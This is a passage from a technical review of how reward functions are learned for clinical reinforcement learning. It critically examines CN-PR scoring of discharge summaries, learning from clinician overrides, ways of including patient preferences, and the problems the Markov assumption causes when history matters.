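| 3 | Survived with severe lasting damage, or left for end-of-life care |
| 4 | Recovered partly, with significant illness remaining |
| 5 | Recovered well |

In principle, 25,370 scored stays can form more than 320 million pairs without a clinician having to compare any of them, although many pairs would be ties. The pairs contain no more information than the scores used to form them.

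For a preferred stay $i$ and another stay $j$, the loss is

$$w_{ij}\,\ln\!\Big(1+e^{\,m_{ij}-(R_i-R_j)}\Big),\qquad w_{ij}=\Delta_{ij}\,\eta_i\eta_j,\qquad m_{ij}=m_0+\alpha\Delta_{ij}.$$

$R$ is the return, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference between the two scores, and $\eta$ is the relevance rating. Without $w$ and $m$, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The weight $w$ makes a pair count more when its scores differ clearly and its summaries are informative. Scores of 5 and 2 with relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a weight of 2.16, while scores of 5 and 4 with ratings of 0.5 each give 0.25. The margin $m$ pushes the returns further apart when the scores differ more.

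The formula therefore treats the scores as evenly spaced, so the gap between dying after a long decline and surviving with severe damage counts as much as the gap between partial and good recovery. The clinicians who checked the scores were not asked whether they agreed with this spacing, although the spacing affects how much risk a policy should take.

Before training the policy, the researchers also compress each step's reward with the function tanh. This preserves the ranking of single steps but can change the ranking of whole stays. For example, a stay with step rewards of 3 and 0 has a higher total than a stay with 1.4 and 1.4 (3 versus 2.8), but after compression with a scale of 1, its total is lower (1.00 versus 1.77).

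### How well the scores and the reward held up

Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, independently scored 150 summaries. Tan and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. On this measure, the language model agreed with a clinician about as well as two clinicians agreed with each other (0.910 and 0.917). Agreement on relevance was lower, at 0.661 and 0.684 respectively.

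The kappa is high partly because some of the task is easy, since a summary normally makes clear whether the patient died. Two clinicians gave the same score 74% of the time, and nearly all their disagreements were by one point. Many of these were probably about distinctions such as partial versus good recovery, which are the ones CN-PR is meant to add to a reward based on survival. If disagreements are independent across summaries, two clinicians would agree on the scores of both stays in a pair only about 54% of the time.

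To check that the reward depended on the scores, the researchers shuffled the scores among patients and retrained the reward. They also applied a version of the reward, without further adjustment, to 4,404 patients in a database from Amsterdam. That database lacks some of the measurements, so they trained this version on the Boston data using only the measurements both databases have. The table shows rank correlations between each reward's total and patient outcomes.

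| Reward | Hospital | Days free of organ support | Death | Vasopressor burden | Fluid burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | Boston | 0.48 | −0.57 | −0.30 | −0.18 |
| CN-PR, shuffled scores | Boston | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Survival only | Boston | 0.38 | −0.64 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| CN-PR | Amsterdam | 0.74 | −0.69 | −0.45 | −0.17 |
| CN-PR, shuffled scores | Amsterdam | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
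| Survival only | Amsterdam | 0.68 | −0.76 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

The learned reward tracks recovery and treatment burden better than survival alone does. Shuffling the scores removes almost all of the relationship, so the training procedure does not produce such correlations from just any labels. The shuffling test doesn't show that the scores measure the quality of care, because scores that measured only how sick the patients were would also pass it. The Amsterdam result is encouraging, but it tests only the reward, because the language model did not read any Dutch summaries.

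In Boston, CN-PR also had a correlation of 0.59 with where patients went after discharge, compared with 0.41 for survival alone. Some of this correlation is built in, because the language model's input for scoring included the discharge destination. A useful further test would be to train the same network on scores computed from survival, new dialysis and discharge destination, without any text. If that network did as well, the summaries would be adding little.

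### What the policy results can and cannot show

Tan and colleagues trained policies on CN-PR and on the three hand-written rewards. They then measured how far clinicians' doses were from each policy's recommendations, and whether a greater distance was associated with worse outcomes. They did not compare the policies' total rewards because each policy maximises a different total, so the comparison would not show which is best. The analysis adjusted for age, other illnesses and four measures of the patient's initial condition. The table shows the change in outcome associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance.

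| Policy | Days free of organ support | Odds of death | Hours until shock ended | Fluid per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | −0.84 | × 1.62 | +7.8 | +61 mL |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.64 | × 1.65 | +5.4 | +17 mL |
| Survival only | −0.62 | × 1.65 | +5.1 | +18 mL |
| NEWS2 | −0.49 | × 1.36 | +6.5 | +32 mL |
| Random doses | +0.21 | × 0.99 | −4.2 | +15 mL |

Agreement with the CN-PR policy has the strongest association with recovery, and its association with survival is about as strong as for the best hand-written rewards. The pattern is similar in Amsterdam, with smaller differences.

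However, the last row suggests a problem with the measure. Random recommendations contain no medical knowledge, so distance from them should not predict outcomes. But patients whose treatment was further from these recommendations had more days without organ support and came out of shock four hours sooner. In Amsterdam, they also had 27% higher odds of death. The researchers call the random policy's associations weak or inconsistent, but several of them are clearly different from zero.

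A likely explanation is that distance partly measures how much treatment a patient received. Dose levels run from 0 to 4, so random recommendations average 2, and untreated patients, who tend to be healthier, are further from them than patients who get moderate doses. The CN-PR policy usually recommends little for milder cases, so patients far from it may be those who received a lot of treatment because they were deteriorating. Adjusting for their initial condition would not fully remove this effect. The result for fluid is nearly circular, since patients who receive more fluid than a sparing policy recommends will have received more fluid.

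### The summary's author knows how the story ended

Doctors judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners assessed the trainees' diagnostic decisions in six short cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave a good or a bad outcome. Supervisors rated the decisions an average of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome. After a bad one, they gave an average of 5.25 and wrote more negative comments.

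Hindsight bias is a related problem. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that reviewers who know the final diagnosis overestimate how likely it was when the doctor had to decide. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit* found both outcome bias and hindsight bias in physicians' judgements of acute cases, and suggests that short written cases may understate them. A full chart contains more details that seem, in retrospect, to have pointed to the bad outcome.

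This problem occurs twice with a discharge summary, because both its author and the language model know the outcome. That is harmless if the score only measures how well the patient did, but the instructions for CN-PR also cover the quality of treatment, including whether a death had avoidable elements and whether shock was managed promptly. The same delay in starting a vasopressor may be left out of a survivor's summary but emphasized in the summary of a patient who died. More data would not correct this, because the errors are all biased in the same direction.

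The scale also limits how far good care can raise a score. Excellent treatment of a dying patient can score at most 2, while treatment of a robust patient may score 5 despite mistakes. Since sicker patients receive more drugs, the learned reward may penalise drugs that were needed. However, it rates moderate doses above minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which is some evidence against a simple version of this error.

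The order of the lowest scores is also debatable. CN-PR ranks a slow, expected death above a sudden one, so a policy can improve its return by prolonging a death it cannot prevent. For example, a patient who leaves for a hospice and dies there the next day gets a 3, but one who dies in hospital a day earlier gets a 2.

The score also covers more time than the reward does. A summary describes the whole hospital stay, but the trajectory covers at most 72 hours around the diagnosis of sepsis. If a patient recovers from sepsis and then has a serious complication two weeks later, the complication can lower the score, and the reward has to account for that using only those 72 hours.

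Researchers could reduce these problems by scoring notes written before the outcome was known, such as daily progress notes. Tan and colleagues suggest using notes from throughout the stay, but their aim is to learn how the reward changes over time. Researchers could also pair only patients who arrived in a similar condition and had the same survival outcome. This would leave fewer pairs, but the preferences would be less likely to reflect severity or luck.

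### Learning from rejected recommendations

Clinicians already reject many computer recommendations. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. The usual explanation is that the alerts are annoying or irrelevant. Singh and colleagues propose treating each rejection as a preference for what the clinician did instead. For example, if a clinician changes a recommended dose from 10 mg to 5 mg, the program learns that the drug was acceptable but the dose was too high.

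The difficulty is that clinicians reject recommendations for many reasons, and only some of these concern what good care is.

| Reason for the rejection | Example | What the program should revise |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The patient has stopped taking a drug, but the chart doesn't mention it | Its description of the patient |
| Clinical disagreement | High potassium makes a recommended drug a bad choice | The reward |
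| Lack of time | The clinician will discuss the drug next week | Nothing |
| Local rules | A cardiologist must approve the drug | Its description of the clinic |
| Inexperience | The clinician has never started this drug | Its estimate of the clinician's skill |

Clinicians rarely state the reason, so the program has to infer it from their past decisions and those of their colleagues. It also estimates each clinician's skill in a given field, $\kappa$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability that the clinician prefers treatment $a'$ to the recommended treatment $r$ is then

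$$P(a'\succ r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\kappa)\,[R(a')-R(r)]}},\qquad \beta(\kappa)=\beta_0+\beta_1\kappa .$$

This is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*. Suppose a program correctly recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that keeps many people with heart failure out of hospital. Of 50 clinicians, the 35 without experience of the drug refer the patient to a cardiologist, and the 15 with experience prescribe it. A program that weights all 50 equally will learn that referral is better and stop recommending the drug.

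Whether the correction works depends on its settings. In the proposed loss, $\beta$ appears both in the probability and as a weight on the answer, so a clinician's initial influence on the reward is proportional to $\beta^2$. If skill is 0.2 for the inexperienced clinicians and 0.9 for the others, with $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_0=0.5$, the inexperienced group has a total influence of 17 and the experienced group 29, so the program keeps recommending the drug. If $\beta_0$ is 1.5 instead, the totals are 101 and 86, and the program stops recommending it.

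The estimate of skill is also circular. The program rates clinicians as skilled if they act as its learned reward predicts, and it learns that reward mainly from the clinicians it rates as skilled. If most clinicians share a bad habit, the program could learn to reward that habit and rate the few who avoid it as incompetent. Singh and colleagues therefore want to check the finished reward against patients' later outcomes. They acknowledge that this requires careful causal analysis, because patients whose doctors reject a recommendation may differ from other patients.

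Their proposal also requires that clinicians differ in skill, that the clinic can observe later outcomes, and that payment depends on patients' health instead of the number of visits. The reward also depends on the payment contract. This is hard to justify if the reward is supposed to describe good care, since a patient's best treatment shouldn't change with the doctor's contract. It would make more sense to use the contract to explain clinicians' behavior.

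Overrides could supply a lot of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would respond to 400–600 recommendations a week. But responding to 500 in a 40-hour week would leave less than five minutes for each, even if the clinician did nothing else. Many acceptances would probably be automatic and therefore weak evidence of what the clinician prefers.

An override also compares treatments rather than outcomes, so it reflects Q-values, as ordinary treatment records do. Unlike those records, it shows which alternative the clinician considered and rejected.

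This source also isn't fully offline. A hospital can collect overrides only after an AI system has begun making recommendations, and patients receive the recommended treatment when their doctors accept it. Once the system stops suggesting a treatment, it gets no more responses from doctors that might show this was a mistake. Singh and colleagues developed the proposal while working on a live system for chronic care, but they report no test of it and say that validation is under way.

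### Asking patients

Patients can value the same treatment result differently. In *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, Zhong and Wang (2026) give the example of epilepsy drugs, which prevent seizures but can impair thinking. A student who lives in a city may give up driving to be able to think clearly, then change their mind after moving to the suburbs.

Their method gives patients a questionnaire at each stage of treatment and uses the answers to estimate a preference $h$. It then combines two outcomes, efficacy $F$ and freedom from side effects $S$:

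$$U=\Phi(h)\,F+\big(1-\Phi(h)\big)\,S .$$

The function $\Phi$ turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose treatment A scores 8 for efficacy and 2 for freedom from side effects, and treatment B scores 5 and 6. A patient with $h=0$ weighs both outcomes equally, so B is better (5.5 against 5.0). For a patient with $h=1$, efficacy has a weight of 0.84, so A is better (7.0 against 5.2). The method finds the best rule for the last stage first and works backwards, so earlier decisions take later ones into account.

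In simulations with one decision between two treatments, the method chose correctly for 87% of patients when it learned from 300 people and for 97% when it learned from 1,000. An earlier method chose correctly for 71% and 77%, respectively. With two decisions among three treatments each and 1,000 people, the newer method got both decisions right for 90–92% of patients when the true rule was a decision tree and for 82–83% when it was not. The newer method builds decision trees, so it was better suited to the simulations where the true rule was one.

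Zhong and Wang used only simulated patients, whose questionnaire answers came from the same kind of model that the method assumes. The questionnaire can rank patients by how much they care about efficacy, but $h=0$ means equal weight only because the formula defines it that way. Direct choices between treatments would test whether that weight is right.

*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* deals with disagreement between patients and physicians. It makes one prediction from a description written for the community and another from a description written for physicians, then combines them with a weight, $\alpha$, that ranges from 0 (only the physicians' version counts) to 1 (only the community's does). PiPrO learns $\alpha$ from how often each group endorses its recommendations. Its tests used 10,000 synthetic cases with an outcome such as whether patients took their medication,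 so it has not yet produced a reward for a series of treatments.

As expected, the program gave more weight to physicians when the researchers added random errors to the community's feedback, and more to the community when they biased the physicians' feedback. But the program was maximising endorsement rather than accuracy. When only one group's feedback was unreliable, the learned weight tended towards 0 or 1, although predictions were most accurate with $\alpha$ between about 0.4 and 0.6.

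A more basic problem is that each synthetic case had one correct answer, so a group that disagreed with it was wrong, whereas real disagreements are often about values. PiPrO gives the example of a study in which patients and clinicians ranked six features of cholesterol drugs. Patients ranked liver damage just above how the drug is taken and how often, but clinicians ranked those last two features at the bottom. Learning which group gives more reliable feedback would not settle whose ranking should count.

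### Whose values should the reward contain?

Patients and clinicians often agree on the broad order of outcomes but not on how much more one matters than another. In the COVID-19 study *International Survey to Establish Prioritized Outcomes for Trials*, both groups ranked death and respiratory failure highest. On a scale from 1 to 9, health professionals rated the importance of death at 9.0, while patients and their families rated it at 7.5. That difference could change a policy that weighs survival against the burden of treatment.

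Not everyone shares CN-PR's assumption that any survival is better than death, either. *Admission to intensive care* reports that many older people value life highly and want intensive care, but it also describes a large body of research, mostly from Western countries, in which older people rate permanent dependency as worse than death. In *Does context matter?*, people in Australia rated 15.5% of the described states of ill health as worse than death, compared with 12.2% in the United Kingdom and 5.3% in Ireland. These shares rose to 32.5%, 24.6% and 14.7% when the descriptions added a life expectancy of three months and limited support.

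A reward based on patients' average preferences can recommend the wrong treatment for some of them. Suppose full recovery is worth 1 and death 0, and an operation gives an even chance of each, so its expected value is 0.5. Without the operation, the patient is certain to survive with permanent dependency. One patient values dependency at 0.8 and another at −0.2. The average is 0.3, so the reward favors the operation for both, although the first patient would be better off without it.

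It is probably fairest to let patients decide how to weigh the outcomes, and to use medical evidence and clinicians' knowledge to estimate how treatments affect those outcomes. Giordani and colleagues' design allows this because it separates the two. They also say that clinical use should ideally include patients' preferences. Some of the necessary data may already exist. *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found 18 studies in which people chose between described treatments. But the studies covered 115 different features, so combining them into one reward would be difficult.

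Many patients in septic shock cannot answer questions. Their families or earlier statements may help, but a hospital will often have to rely on surveys of other people. It could calculate the recommended treatment under several plausible sets of values. If the recommendation stays the same, the patient's exact values don't matter for that decision. If it changes, the system should show the doctor which trade-off is responsible, so the doctor can discuss it with the family.

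## What happens when the right decision depends on the patient's history?

Clinicians' decisions and preferences usually reflect more than one moment of a patient's illness. Most of the methods described so far use only the recorded current state and assume that it contains all the relevant history. This Markov assumption combines three claims, about how patients respond, how clinicians decide and what counts as a good result, and each can fail while the others hold.

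### Three claims in one assumption

Insulin is a clear exception to the claim that a patient's next state depends only on the current state and treatment. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (Basu, Legault and colleagues, 2023) points out that drugs take time to act and continue to act after the dose. If two people have the same blood glucose but only one has recently injected insulin, their glucose will differ an hour later. The reward can still depend on the current state alone, because a healthy glucose level is equally good no matter when the last injection was.

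Researchers also assume that the clinician's decision depends only on the current state. But a doctor who sees a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg may start a vasopressor if the pressure was 80 an hour ago, and wait if it was 50. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) show that physicians gave different vasopressor doses to sepsis patients in the same recorded state. They attribute this to the patients' histories, though unrecorded information could also explain it.

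The remaining claim is that the value of a treatment or outcome depends only on the current state. Doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, can damage the heart, and the risk rises with the total dose a patient has ever received. The same dose can therefore be reasonable for one patient and too dangerous for another whose readings are identical today. (A reward for the change from one step to the next, like the SOFA and lactate reward, is still Markovian, because the program sees both ends of the step.)

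Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, show that if the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and treatment, some policy based only on the current state does at least as well as any policy that also uses history. So when clinicians' decisions depend on the patient's history, either the recorded state leaves out something useful or the clinicians are following a habit that doesn't help.

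| What depends on the past | Effect on IRL | Effect on preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| The next state | Misjudges what a drug does, so the reward for giving it is wrong | Can learn the right reward, but the policy misjudges what a drug does |
| The clinician's decision | Treats a consistent response to a trend as random variation | Little direct effect, because the method doesn't model how clinicians chose treatments |
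| The value of a treatment or outcome | Averages over patients for whom the same dose has different value | Receives comparisons that no sum of single-step rewards can fit |

### The same blood pressure with opposite trends

Suppose 1,000 patients have a mean arterial pressure of 65. In half of them it has fallen from 80, and in the other half it has risen from 50. Low pressure at the next step subtracts 5 points from the reward, giving a vasopressor subtracts 1, and nothing after that step affects the reward. Clinicians know each patient's trend and choose whether to give the drug according to the Boltzmann formula at temperature 1.

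For patients whose pressure is falling, the drug reduces the chance of low pressure from 90% to 20%. This is worth 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 2.5 points, so clinicians give it to 92% of them. For patients whose pressure is rising, the chance is 10% with or without the drug, so the drug only loses a point, and 27% receive it.

| Patients | Given the drug | Low pressure next, with the drug | Low pressure next, without it |
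|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 92% | 20% | 90% |
| Rising | 27% | 10% | 10% |
| All, ignoring the trend | 60% | 18% | 18% |

If a program's state includes only the current pressure, its data are those in the last row. The drug appears to do nothing there, because clinicians gave it mainly to patients who were getting worse. At temperature 1, a treatment rate of 60% implies that the drug's Q-value is about 0.4 higher than that of no treatment. Better blood pressure can't account for this difference, even if the program includes the 5-point penalty for low pressure. The program therefore assigns a reward of +0.4 to giving the drug itself, when the true value is −1.

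Adding the previous reading corrects this. If $r$ is the reward for giving the drug, then $2.5 = 0.7\times5 + r$ for the falling patients and $-1 = 0 + r$ for the rising patients. Both equations give $r=-1$.

Preference learning leads to the opposite mistake with these records. When clinicians compare two patients with normal pressure, they prefer the one who didn't need the drug, so the program can learn the correct reward of −1 for giving the drug. But if the policy is based only on the current pressure, the drug appears to lower the reward and bring no benefit, so the policy never gives it.

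| Policy | Average points per patient |
|---|---|
| Treat only the falling patients | −1.25 |
| Clinicians | −1.48 |
| IRL without the trend: treat everyone | −1.75 |
| Preference learning without the trend: treat no one | −2.50 |

Here the correct reward leads to a worse policy than the reward from IRL, whose error partly offsets the error about the drug's effect. A hospital that improved only its reward function could therefore make treatment worse.

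### When harm adds up

Suppose a chemotherapy drug does more good than harm for the first four doses and net harm after that. Patients visit six times with the same recorded state each time, and clinicians stop the drug after the fourth dose. Because clinicians give the drug at two thirds of these visits, IRL infers a reward of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for giving it. The policy that maximizes this reward gives all six doses.

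In preference learning, clinicians might prefer four doses to two and, just as strongly, four doses to six. If every dose has the same reward, the first preference requires that reward to be positive and the second requires it to be negative. With equal numbers of both comparisons, the best-fitting reward is zero, so the policy earns the same reward whether it gives the drug or stops it. More comparisons of the same kind would not help. Short excerpts make the problem worse, because a clinician who sees only two visits can't tell whether they were the third and fourth or the fifth and sixth.

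Adding the number of earlier doses to the state would solve the problem for both methods, as long as someone realizes that the total dose matters.

### How to test the assumption

Shi and colleagues developed a test of whether the next state depends on more than the current one. It uses two predictions. The forward prediction estimates the next state from the current state and treatment, and the backward prediction estimates the previous state and treatment from the current ones. Let $X_t$ stand for the state $S_t$ and treatment $A_t$ at time $t$. In its simplest form, the test checks whether

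$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(S_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}[f(S_{t+1})\mid X_t]\big)\big(g(X_{t-1})-\mathbb{E}[g(X_{t-1})\mid X_t]\big)\Big]=0 .$$

The first bracket is the part of the next state that can't be predicted from the present state, and the second is the part of the past that can't be inferred from it. If the Markov assumption holds, the two are unrelated. But if glucose repeatedly falls unexpectedly two hours after a large insulin dose, they will be related. The functions $f$ and $g$ are random waves, which can detect relationships that comparing averages would miss. The researchers used 100 random pairs of these functions, also checked longer time gaps, and compared the largest discrepancy with what chance would produce.

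If the test rejects the assumption, the analyst adds an earlier time step to the state and tests again. A process that needs $k$ steps is called a *$k$th-order* Markov decision process.

The researchers applied this procedure to six people with type 1 diabetes, each followed for eight weeks. The hourly state contained average glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. The reward was zero for normal glucose and negative otherwise. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) reports results for this test and a newer one. A small p-value is evidence that the state needs more history. The last column gives the estimated return of a policy trained with that much history, where values closer to zero are better.

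| Hours in the state | p-value, 2020 test | p-value, newer test | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −90.82 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −57.53 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.030 | −63.77 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.240 | −52.57 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.243 | −56.23 |
| 6 | 0.092 | 0.421 | −60.05 |
| 7 | 0.066 | 0.436 | −63.70 |
| 8 | 0.069 | 0.485 | −54.85 |
| 9 | 0.091 | 0.360 | −65.08 |
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.338 | −59.59 |

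At the usual 5% threshold, both tests stop at four hours, so the data fit a fourth-order process. This is medically plausible because rapid-acting insulin works for roughly that long. The estimated return also improves by 42% as the history lengthens from one to four hours.

The evidence is strong for using more than one hour of history, but weaker for using exactly four. The second hour provides 87% of the improvement, and adding the third makes the estimate worse. After that, the returns go up and down without a clear pattern. Each return is an average over 20 ways of splitting the same six people into three for training and three for testing, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. Shi considers the newer test's p-values more reliable. With that test and the original study's 1% threshold, testing would stop at three hours, or possibly two.

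The test also covers only part of the Markov assumption. It examines how glucose responds, not whether the person choosing the insulin dose considered earlier readings. If they did, an error in the forward prediction could cause a false alarm, because the test's protection against such errors assumes that the dose depended only on the current state. The test also cannot show whether the value of an outcome depends on history, because the researchers defined the reward from the next glucose reading.

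Sometimes no fixed number of past readings is enough, because the readings are only clues to a hidden state. This kind of problem is called a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). For example, a patient may have a hidden infection and imperfect test results. The original researchers simulated a POMDP as a game in which a player listens for a tiger behind one of two doors but sometimes mishears. Every sound adds information, however old. With at least 100 recorded games, the test nearly always rejected histories of up to seven steps as too short.

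### Do clinicians use history?

Researchers can test whether decisions depend on history by comparing how well a model predicts treatment with and without the patient's history. Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) did this for four conditions in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*

| Condition | Patients | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Alzheimer's disease | 1,605 | Whether to order an MRI scan |
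| Rheumatoid arthritis | 4,391 | Which of 8 therapies to use |
| Sepsis | 20,932 | Which of 25 treatment options to use |
| Severe flare-up of chronic lung disease | 7,977 | Which of 25 treatment options to use |

Simple models did substantially worse when they ignored the patient's history, but they became competitive with more complex models after the researchers added a few recent values and summaries of older ones. Richer histories helped more for some groups of patients and some uses than for others.

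Including the patient's history can improve predictions of treatment even when clinicians weren't thinking about the past. A drip that runs for eight hours appears in two consecutive four-hour steps, so the previous treatment predicts the next one even if nobody reconsidered it. If the reward can depend on any feature of the state, IRL may turn this persistence into a reward for repeating doses. One safeguard is to let the transition model and policy use the full history while restricting the reward to things clinicians might care about.

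To test whether the value of an outcome depends on earlier treatment, a hospital could ask clinicians to compare patients whose recent courses are identical but whose earlier doses differ. If the earlier doses change the clinicians' answers, the reward function needs to include those doses.

### Remedies

| Remedy | Used with patient records? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add past readings and doses to the state | Yes, for several diseases | More variables, and so more data |
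| Learn a summary of the history | Yes, including sepsis | Doctors can't easily read the summary |
| Use a reward machine | No, only simulated tasks | Someone has to define the relevant events |
| Predict "what-if" outcomes | Yes, for antibiotics | Needs reliable estimates of treatment effects |
| Learn history-dependent limits | Yes, for sepsis and ventilation | Still needs a hand-written reward |
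| Score whole trajectories | Not yet in the work described here | Hard to tell which treatment deserves credit |

"Used with patient records" means different things in different rows. The studies in the first two rows predicted treatments or trained policies on a known reward. Only the work on what-if outcomes inferred a reward from clinicians' decisions. The work on limits inferred a penalty to use alongside an existing reward.

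### Adding the past to the state

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) explains that, in theory, the complete history of observations and treatments always contains enough information. But almost every patient's complete history is unique, so a program would have no similar patients to learn from. Researchers therefore keep the last few steps, or summarize older ones with a total, an average or a maximum.

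A short window of recent data leaves out an allergic reaction from last week. A maximum or average keeps older information but loses its order. Blood pressures of 50, 80 and 65 have the same average and maximum as 80, 50 and 65, although the first patient's pressure is now falling and the second's is rising. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that current measurements, the latest treatment and its result, and simple summaries of earlier history are a reasonable starting point.

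Pharmacology can sometimes replace many past doses with one number. Basu and colleagues calculate an *effective dose*,

$$e_t=\lambda e_{t-1}+a_{t-1},$$

where $a_{t-1}$ is the previous dose and $\lambda$ is the share of the drug's effect that remains after each step. With $\lambda=0.8$, a dose of 5 units contributes 5 at the next step, then 4, then 3.2. They tested this on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. It controlled glucose about as well as a policy with a learned memory, and used much less time and computer memory.

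They argue that the current glucose and the remaining active insulin are enough. The four-hour result above may be consistent with this, because the state in that study did not include remaining insulin, and the additional hours may have supplied the same information indirectly.

The formula assumes that the effect is strongest at the first step, fades at a constant rate and simply adds to the effects of other doses. It can therefore represent a prolonged effect but not a delayed one. The right $\lambda$ also differs between patients, and the researchers considered each drug in isolation, although septic patients often receive several drugs that affect one another.

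### Learned summaries

A *recurrent network* reads a patient's record in order and updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory. An *attention-based* network can look back at every earlier step and learn how heavily to weigh each one. Neither requires researchers to decide in advance which past events matter. In the four conditions Matsson and colleagues studied, interpretable models with learned summaries of the patient's history predicted treatment about as well as uninterpretable models.

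*Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a learned summary of the patient's history to sepsis treatment, with a reward based only on survival. Training favours summaries that correlate with three established severity scores, including SOFA, which gives the summaries some clinical meaning. However, a summary that tracks severity closely might still leave out other information that matters for treatment, such as the total dose of a toxic drug.

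*CLR-voyance* (2026) gives a language model the events of a hospital admission in their original order, without summarizing them first, up to a limit of 65,536 tokens (short pieces of text). This makes preprocessing less likely to remove something important, but a doctor who wants to check the model's advice still has to find out which events influenced it.

### Reward machines

When the reward itself depends on history, a *reward machine* can keep track of what has happened. It has a small number of internal states. Each event moves it to another state, or leaves it where it is, and produces a reward. For example, doctors treating sepsis should ideally take blood cultures before giving antibiotics, because antibiotics can prevent the cultures from identifying the infection. A machine for this rule could look like this:

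| Machine's state | If staff take cultures | If staff give antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| No cultures yet | Reward 0, move to "cultures taken" | Reward 1, move to "treated" |
| Cultures taken | Reward 0, no change | Reward 2, move to "treated" |
| Treated | Reward 0, no change | Reward 0, no change |

The reward for antibiotics depends on the patient's history, but it becomes Markovian once the patient's state includes the machine's state. The table is also easy for a doctor to check.

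Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer such machines from behaviour alone. Their program generates a candidate machine, computes how an expert would act under it, and compares this with what the expert did. It then changes some entries at random and usually keeps changes that improve the fit. In a simulated coffee-delivery task, the resulting policy earned an average of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for the expert. The policy could do better because it followed the inferred reward exactly, while the expert made random mistakes.

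That study did not test the method on patients. The method assumes the analyst knows the transition model, the relevant events, the possible reward values and the number of machine states. The number of candidate tables also grows very quickly with the size of the machine. A machine with three states, five types of event and three possible rewards has 15 table entries with nine options each, which allows about 206 trillion tables.

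*RLAF* (2025) instead starts with a similar machine written in advance, uses it to compare pairs of trajectory segments, and learns a reward from those comparisons. This worked in simulated tasks and could save clinicians' time when a guideline specifies the correct order of events, but it can only reproduce a goal that someone has already written down.

### "What-if" outcomes

Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, explain a clinician's choice by what would probably have happened under each available treatment. Their method is called *counterfactual IRL*. The reward for treatment $a$ after history $h$ is

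$$R(h,a)=\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y_j(a)\mid h\big],$$

where $Y_j(a)$ is the next value of outcome $j$ if the patient receives $a$, and $w_j$ is how much the clinician cares about that outcome. In the blood pressure example, the method would predict a 90% chance of low pressure for an untreated patient whose pressure is falling and 10% for one whose pressure is rising. It could then explain the different treatments without inventing a preference for vasopressors.

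The method first trains a network to predict outcomes from the full history. The network has to adjust for how clinicians choose treatments based on that history, or it would repeat the mistake of predicting that the drug does nothing. The method then applies apprenticeship learning, using the predicted outcomes as the features.

In a simulation, a cautious doctor gave side effects a weight of −0.7 and tumour size a weight of −0.3. Treatments and earlier measurements affected the patient for five steps. IRL that used only the current readings failed to recover the weights. A version that used the patient's history found the right trade-off, but its estimates varied much more between runs than those of counterfactual IRL.

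The researchers then studied 6,631 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III who received antibiotics. The table shows how often each method matched the clinicians' decisions.

| Method | Current readings only | With history |
|---|---|---|
| IRL with an ordinary outcome model | 70.1% | 77.5% |
| Deep successor features | 73.5% | 75.3% |
| Counterfactual IRL | | 83.4% |

Using the patient's history added 7.4 percentage points for one method but only 1.8 for another, so the benefit depends on how a method uses it. Adjusting for how clinicians chose treatments added another 5.9 points to the better of these results. Part of the gain from history may arise only because patients on antibiotics often stay on them, so a rule that repeats the previous decision would be a useful baseline.

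The largest learned weight was for temperature, followed by white blood cell count. Bica and colleagues note that this agrees with clinical guidelines, because both are signs of infection. The result is reassuring but adds little to what clinicians already knew. The method assumes that the records include everything that affects both treatment and outcome. Because its reward depends only on the next value of each chosen outcome, it can miss harm that builds up over months without changing those measurements.

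### Limits that depend on history

Clinicians may find it easier to recognize dangerous treatment than to define good treatment. Fang and colleagues therefore keep a hand-written reward based on SOFA and learn a separate cost, $c$, from clinicians' records. This approach is called *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*. The policy has to solve

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(h_t,a_t)\Big]\le\kappa ,$$

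where $\kappa$ is the highest total cost allowed. Because the cost depends on the history $h_t$, it can penalize a sudden change in dose as well as a high dose.

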